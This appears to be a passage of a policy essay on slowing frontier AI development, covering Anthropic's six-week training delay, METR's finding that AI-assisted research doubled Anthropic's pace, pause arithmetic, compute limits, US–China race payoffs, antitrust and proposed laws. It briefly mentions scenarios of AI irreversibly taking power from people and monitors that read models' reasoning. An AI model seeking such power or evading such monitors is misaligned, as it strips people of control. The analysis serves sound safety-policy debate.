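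The purchases could have had a large effect because few shares were available. Anthropic had sold only about a twentieth of the company in the offering. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that joining the NASDAQ 100 would force funds to buy $12.7 billion of shares, about an eighth of the amount sold in the offering. The price rose 8.3% on the day Nasdaq announced that change. No comparable estimate is available for MSCI. Traders had also known about the MSCI change for over a week and could have bought early, which would have moved part of the effect to earlier days.

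The timing within the day doesn't settle what caused the rise. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening, when investors could already have read the essay. Index funds usually buy near the close, so their purchases may explain more of the later rise than of the first 7%. But the shares had already gained 24% between their low on 25 November and the close on 27 November. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because Anthropic seemed further ahead.

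Even if the essay did raise the price, investors may not have been rewarding restraint. They may have hoped that the laws Amodei proposed would burden smaller competitors more, or been relieved that the delay was so short.

The cost of such a delay would be hard to see in any case. If it moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and did no other damage, the company would lose about 1% of its value at a discount rate of 10% a year, which is small compared with the daily movements of these shares. The loss would be larger if customers left for good. To find out whether investors reward restraint, researchers would need to study many unexpected announcements by different companies and compare the price changes with those of similar companies that announced nothing.

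### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for building the technology it warns about starts from the futility argument. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. A 2023 Vox profile, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, describes an early version of the argument, that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models.

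In *Part 2*, Amodei explains how he expects this to influence other companies, through a process he calls a race to the top. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that rivals can copy them, and it adopts practices that attract good staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

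There is some evidence that one company's voluntary restraint leads others to follow. Competitors published their own safety policies after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic promised the same. They might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for safety policies and the July attack had embarrassed OpenAI. Companies also gave up fairly little by adopting these practices, and they have copied each other's exceptions, which let a company relax its precautions if its rivals do.

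Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best available safety practices are far from adequate. thezvi also sees less need for Anthropic to lead, since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. Finally, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job, which could mislead the companies they turn down.

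Others argue that Anthropic makes it respectable to build dangerous AI. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira: "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". By November 2026, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

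How much Anthropic has accelerated AI depends on what would have happened without it. If its rivals are a few months behind and would have worked at the same speed without it, its absence would have delayed the frontier by only those few months. But its products may have drawn investment into the industry and frightened competitors into working faster. The same uncertainty limits Anthropic's claim to have reduced the danger, because nobody can observe how careful OpenAI or Google would have been without it.

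A different objection is that talk of danger serves established companies. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. Albergotti thought the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings, but sincere people can still propose rules that favour their own company. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests and evaluators, while a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay the same amount with far less money. Anthropic's voluntary delay is harder to explain this way, because it binds no competitor.

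### Whether the pace changed

The best outside evidence on a developer's pace comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

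The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

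Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees said that AI mostly assisted researchers and did little important work entirely on its own.

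The comparison has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The result also depends on unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

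Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

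No published measurement shows a slowdown. METR's study ended a month before the November essay, so it cannot measure the delay's effect, but it covers the first weeks after Amodei's September call. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI, so nobody can tell whether the company's pauses slowed its research or only changed the order of the work.

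The November delay seems too short to reverse the acceleration. If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier pace and makes no progress for six weeks, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as before over a full year. To return to its old pace through pauses alone, it would have to stop for 26 weeks a year, or 12 to 35 weeks on METR's range. The actual delay affects only the pretraining of one model, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

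If Anthropic delayed the start of training in January, benchmark scores would reflect the delay only after the company had trained and tested the new model. Even then, a later or weaker model could result from technical problems as easily as from restraint. Evaluators could tell which only if they had seen the original plan.

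## Which forms of restraint, and how much, could change the path

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused part of their work for a few weeks or months while their rivals carried on. How much such a pause delays a technology depends mainly on how far behind the next developer is and how much of the work actually stops.

### How much time a pause can buy

Suppose a leader and a follower advance at the same speed, and neither reacts to what the other does. If the leader stops completely, the frontier stands still until the leader starts again or the follower catches up, so the delay equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. The table illustrates this rule and is not a forecast.

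| Who holds back | Lead over the next developer | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops for six weeks | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| Leader stops for a year | 3 months | 3 months |
| Leader works at half speed for six months | 3 months | 3 months |
| All close rivals stop for a year | 6 months | 6 months |
| All close rivals stop for two years | 12 months | 12 months |

A leader that is three months ahead and stops for a year is nine months behind when it returns. Working at half speed also uses up the lead, but over six months instead of three. The extra time in front helps if the leader's safety researchers need to study the most advanced models.

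When all close rivals stop together, the time they gain is limited by their lead over the best developer outside the agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in a November essay that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By the rule above, a pause by every American company would gain 12 months at most, even if it lasted five years. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. American restraint would barely reach the low end of that range unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

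Rivals do react, however. If investors and engineers leave a paused leader for its follower, the follower speeds up. If it becomes 50% faster, it closes a three-month lead in two months. If the leader stays paused, then six months after the pause began, the technology is as advanced as it would have been without the pause, and from then on it is further ahead.

A follower may also slow down when it has less to copy. Chinese companies learn from American ones by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would advance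 at between one third and two thirds of their present speed without American progress to learn from.

A pause of a few weeks probably does little to speed followers up or slow them down. A follower cannot build a data centre in six weeks, and it can still copy the leader's existing models.

### Which work has to stop

The rule also assumes that a pause stops all progress. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect, but the effect would still be a small fraction of the six weeks that a complete stop would gain.

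Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend that substantially. Lifland's model gives the following median delays if the rule applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

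| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing a training run causes a single delay, but a waiting period applies to each new model. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. The rule therefore has a large effect if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, but hardly slows anyone if AI contributes little to AI research. The AI Futures Project makes this point about a stricter version, which would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect to lose little under such a rule.

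Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Limiting computing power would slow more of the work at once. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a company with a tenth of its present research computing would go through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. Takeoff is the period when AI rapidly improves by doing its own research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of that length. But its model rules out AI accelerating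 through better software alone, an outcome that advocates of pacing fear.

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This has an advantage over a complete stop because companies could keep earning money from their existing models, which would relieve some of the competitive investment pressure that makes them unwilling to slow down.

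### Seven forms compared

| Form | How it could change the path | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining alone | Removes one developer, and its example may persuade others | Gains no more than the lead if rivals carry on at the same speed |
| Timed delay | Uses part of a lead for safety work | Ends on a date, whether or not the work is finished |
| Pledge conditional on rivals | Lets a company slow down without being left behind | Each may wait for the others to move first |
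| Joint moratorium | Removes the pressure from everyone who joins | Outsiders, secret work and a sudden restart |
| Capability ceiling | Allows progress up to a dangerous level | Somebody has to measure the level |
| Redirecting effort | Produces protective work that rivals can also use | The dangerous work continues |
| Law that binds everyone | Holds back the unwilling too | Slow to pass, and stops at the border |

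In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two ways a company can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down while still ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A company might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe, even if another company will cause it anyway. It could still do safety research and share it freely, but the remaining developers would still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

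Redirecting effort depends less on what rivals do, because a published method for detecting deceptive models remains useful even if every competitor races. But, as with Anthropic's 14-day rule, an outsider would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its products would then pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

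The Project would start by devoting about 5% of all computing to safety and raise that share if the results were good. The eventual share of 25% would be a large change even for Anthropic, which devoted a far smaller share to safety in the week it sampled.

### A ceiling on capability

A ceiling is attractive because it restrains only the step people fear. For the DNA printer, companies could agree not to sell a machine that makes strands above a certain length. Anyone could test whether a machine complied, and a company would know before selling it.

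On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers promise not to exceed common limits until they had reached "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, but that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

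One measure Pachocki suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic version of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

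This measure would make a poor limit by itself. Exame notes that laboratories use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. A company can also make a model more capable after pretraining without changing the perplexity measured at that stage, so it could respect the ceiling and still build the kind of model the ceiling was supposed to prevent. Pachocki wants to combine several measures for this reason.

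The condition for lifting the ceiling matters as much as the ceiling itself, because if the condition is vague, each company can decide that it has been met. One milestone Pachocki mentions is an alternative to monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

### How long would be long enough?

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a complete pause and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

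Lifland thinks learning how to make superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two away. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

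His colleagues use an example in *How to pace the US frontier* to illustrate what American regulation might achieve without China. In it, AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking power from people, and regulation reduces this to about 40%. Under regulation, three companies would each carry a risk of about 1% a month, which adds up to 40% in about 17 months. The Project chose these figures to show how a limit on risk could work, and it is very unsure of them. But the figures help explain why the Project values a year of delay and still considers a year far too short.

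Delay also does harm, since people die of diseases that better technology might cure. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. He calculates that if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay would need to lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

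People therefore disagree about how long to delay largely because they disagree about how quickly extra time reduces the danger. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% can gain at most one percentage point, however long the delay. Someone who puts it at 75% and expects steady progress has reason to wait for many years. Someone who expects safety researchers to learn little until they have more powerful models to study may see little value in waiting, even if they think the danger is great.

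Others want a permanent limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

A post on thezvi calls on Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from the fear that others would replace whoever paused. If he would still say no, his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely, are enough for him to oppose a pause.

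### Does slowing down hand the lead to China?

Opponents of restraint argue that China will gain whatever America gives up. Their argument holds if an American pause lasts longer than America's lead, but after a shorter pause American companies would still be ahead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, especially because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier.

The AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the United States' lead. American companies cannot yet protect their models from spies working for a powerful state. If they build a superhuman model before they can guard it, China may have a copy soon after. Developing more slowly while rapidly improving security could leave the country with a larger lead when it matters most.

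*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest. It starts with payoffs that make racing the better choice whatever the rival does, then lowers two of them. If both countries race, the payoff falls from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war. If one country races alone, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, because being first may not be enough to dominate everyone else.

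| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

Racing still does at least as well as holding back, whatever the rival does. The revised payoffs therefore justify restraint only if a country can influence its rival, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it can. If the rival is certain to race against a country that races, holding back has the higher expected payoff when it lowers the rival's chance of racing below two thirds. They warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration. Even so, the case for restraint does not require certainty that the rival will cooperate.

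Carlsmith is more hopeful about the payoffs. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, a risk that may far outweigh the benefit of winning. As in several of the mathematical models, each side's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. However, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the other does.

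### How racing weakens the ability to stop

Some people favor racing now and slowing down later, when AI is more dangerous and safety research can achieve more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that a country or company could do this.

Much safety research consists of testing whether models are dangerous. A test that finds a danger is useful only if somebody can stop the model's development or release. In a race, a company that gets a bad result faces the same pressure to continue as before, and perhaps more if its rivals are close. Racing therefore makes this research less useful.

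If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Companies may move staff and computing power away from safety to keep up. Legislatures, courts and public debate cannot double their speed, and companies that fear being copied will disclose less.

Still, waiting has some advantages. The AI Futures Project points out that a uniform limit on research computing gains the most time while models are fairly weak, although time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. It would therefore prefer to slow down most in the later stages. But it expects that if people wait for a clear signal, the government may change its mind, or more dangerous developments may come before everyone agrees that the signal has appeared.

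### What an agreement needs

According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in 2026 that a joint pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. But a training run is harder to recognise from outside than missiles, which inspectors could count. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

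A complete stop to training is the easiest restraint to check. Auditors inside a company could also check what share of its computing serves customers, and employees could expose false records. Deciding whether an experiment is for safety or for a more capable model requires much more judgement. For an agreement between countries, inspectors would need equipment attached to the data centres, because a government has more ways than a company to hide what it is doing. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips.

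An agreement also needs a trigger. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that strict pacing should begin roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start sooner. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can time an absolute pause well because nobody knows exactly when the critical period will be, and prefers adjustable measures, such as a computing limit that rises over time or a variable-rate tax.

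Ending a moratorium can be as dangerous as failing to start one. Suppose developers stop training for a year but keep buying chips, then use those chips to make a year's progress in the three months after the moratorium ends. The moratorium would have delayed the frontier by only three months, and progress during the catch-up would have been four times as fast as usual. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that this kind of rapid progress requires both that the restriction end suddenly and that developers be able to catch up to where they would otherwise have been. Lifting the restriction gradually would avoid the first condition.

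Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that apply again at each level of capability over one long pause. Developers could move to the next level after meeting its safety standard, and the standard could change if companies outside the agreement were catching up. This gives participants a reason to stay in the agreement, because they can see how to resume development. But it requires an institution that can refuse a powerful company permission to proceed when the company has spent billions preparing for the next level.

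### Permission to agree

Companies that agree to restrain themselves may break competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay their products resembles an agreement to limit output. Courts have not readily accepted safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, rejecting the society's argument that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

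There is good reason for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, their collective restraint harmed the public by delaying a protective technology.

A company that delays its own model has made no agreement with rivals, so it runs little risk under competition law. A pledge that takes effect when named rivals make the same pledge is closer to an agreement, and a joint moratorium clearly is one. Congress could exempt such agreements. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants some protection from competition claims, but nobody has used it for an agreement to slow down a technology.

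### A law that binds everyone

A law would solve the competition problem and restrain companies that refuse to promise anything. Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a waiting period, and proof of better safety before models pass certain levels of capability. Under it, the government could block a model's release or even its use inside the company. Lifland supports much of this but thinks limits on research computing would set the pace better than safety requirements tied to capability.

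The AI Futures Project says the American government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the project's blog disagrees, arguing that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase factory production, not to reduce the output of data centres. Writing a detailed regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, while the American lead over China is probably less than a year. A judge can then suspend the regulation while companies challenge it in court.

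A new statute would give the government clearer authority but would take time. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept independent review. In September, one of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill's main provisions would check how companies manage risk but would not set a general limit on how fast they develop AI.

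The objection that safety rules protect established companies applies to Amodei's plan too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

The details of a law can reduce both dangers. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* notes that the FRONTIER Act's strictest requirements apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A small newcomer would be exempt. The newsletter's greater concern is a shortage of licensed assessors, which could leave growing companies waiting for approval. A limit on computing gives officials less room for favouritism than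 a judgement about risk, because the same number applies to every company.

### What a short delay can achieve besides time

A short delay can show that restraint is possible. Directors who say customers and investors would never tolerate a pause can look at what happened to a company that tried one. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and to help companies and governments learn how to do it properly. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day rule partly as practice. If researchers cannot tell which uses of a new model count as safety work, they can correct the rule before anyone writes a longer delay into law.

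A company can also use a delay to support its case for legislation. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as evidence that it believes in the rules it proposes. A legislator may take a company more seriously when it has already accepted some of the burden. But a company that is holding back also has a commercial reason to want the same rule for its rivals. Somebody other than the company should therefore help design the rule, though the motive doesn't make the rule a bad one.

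A precedent can also set expectations too low. If a six-week pause becomes the norm for responsible developers, a company that needs a year may find it harder to ask for one. Governments and rivals could also take the next pause less seriously if repeated short ones end without visible improvement in safety.

Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing what it improved during its delay, what remained unfinished and why it was ready to resume. Other companies could then judge whether to copy the delay, and legislators would have some evidence about how long a mandatory one should be.
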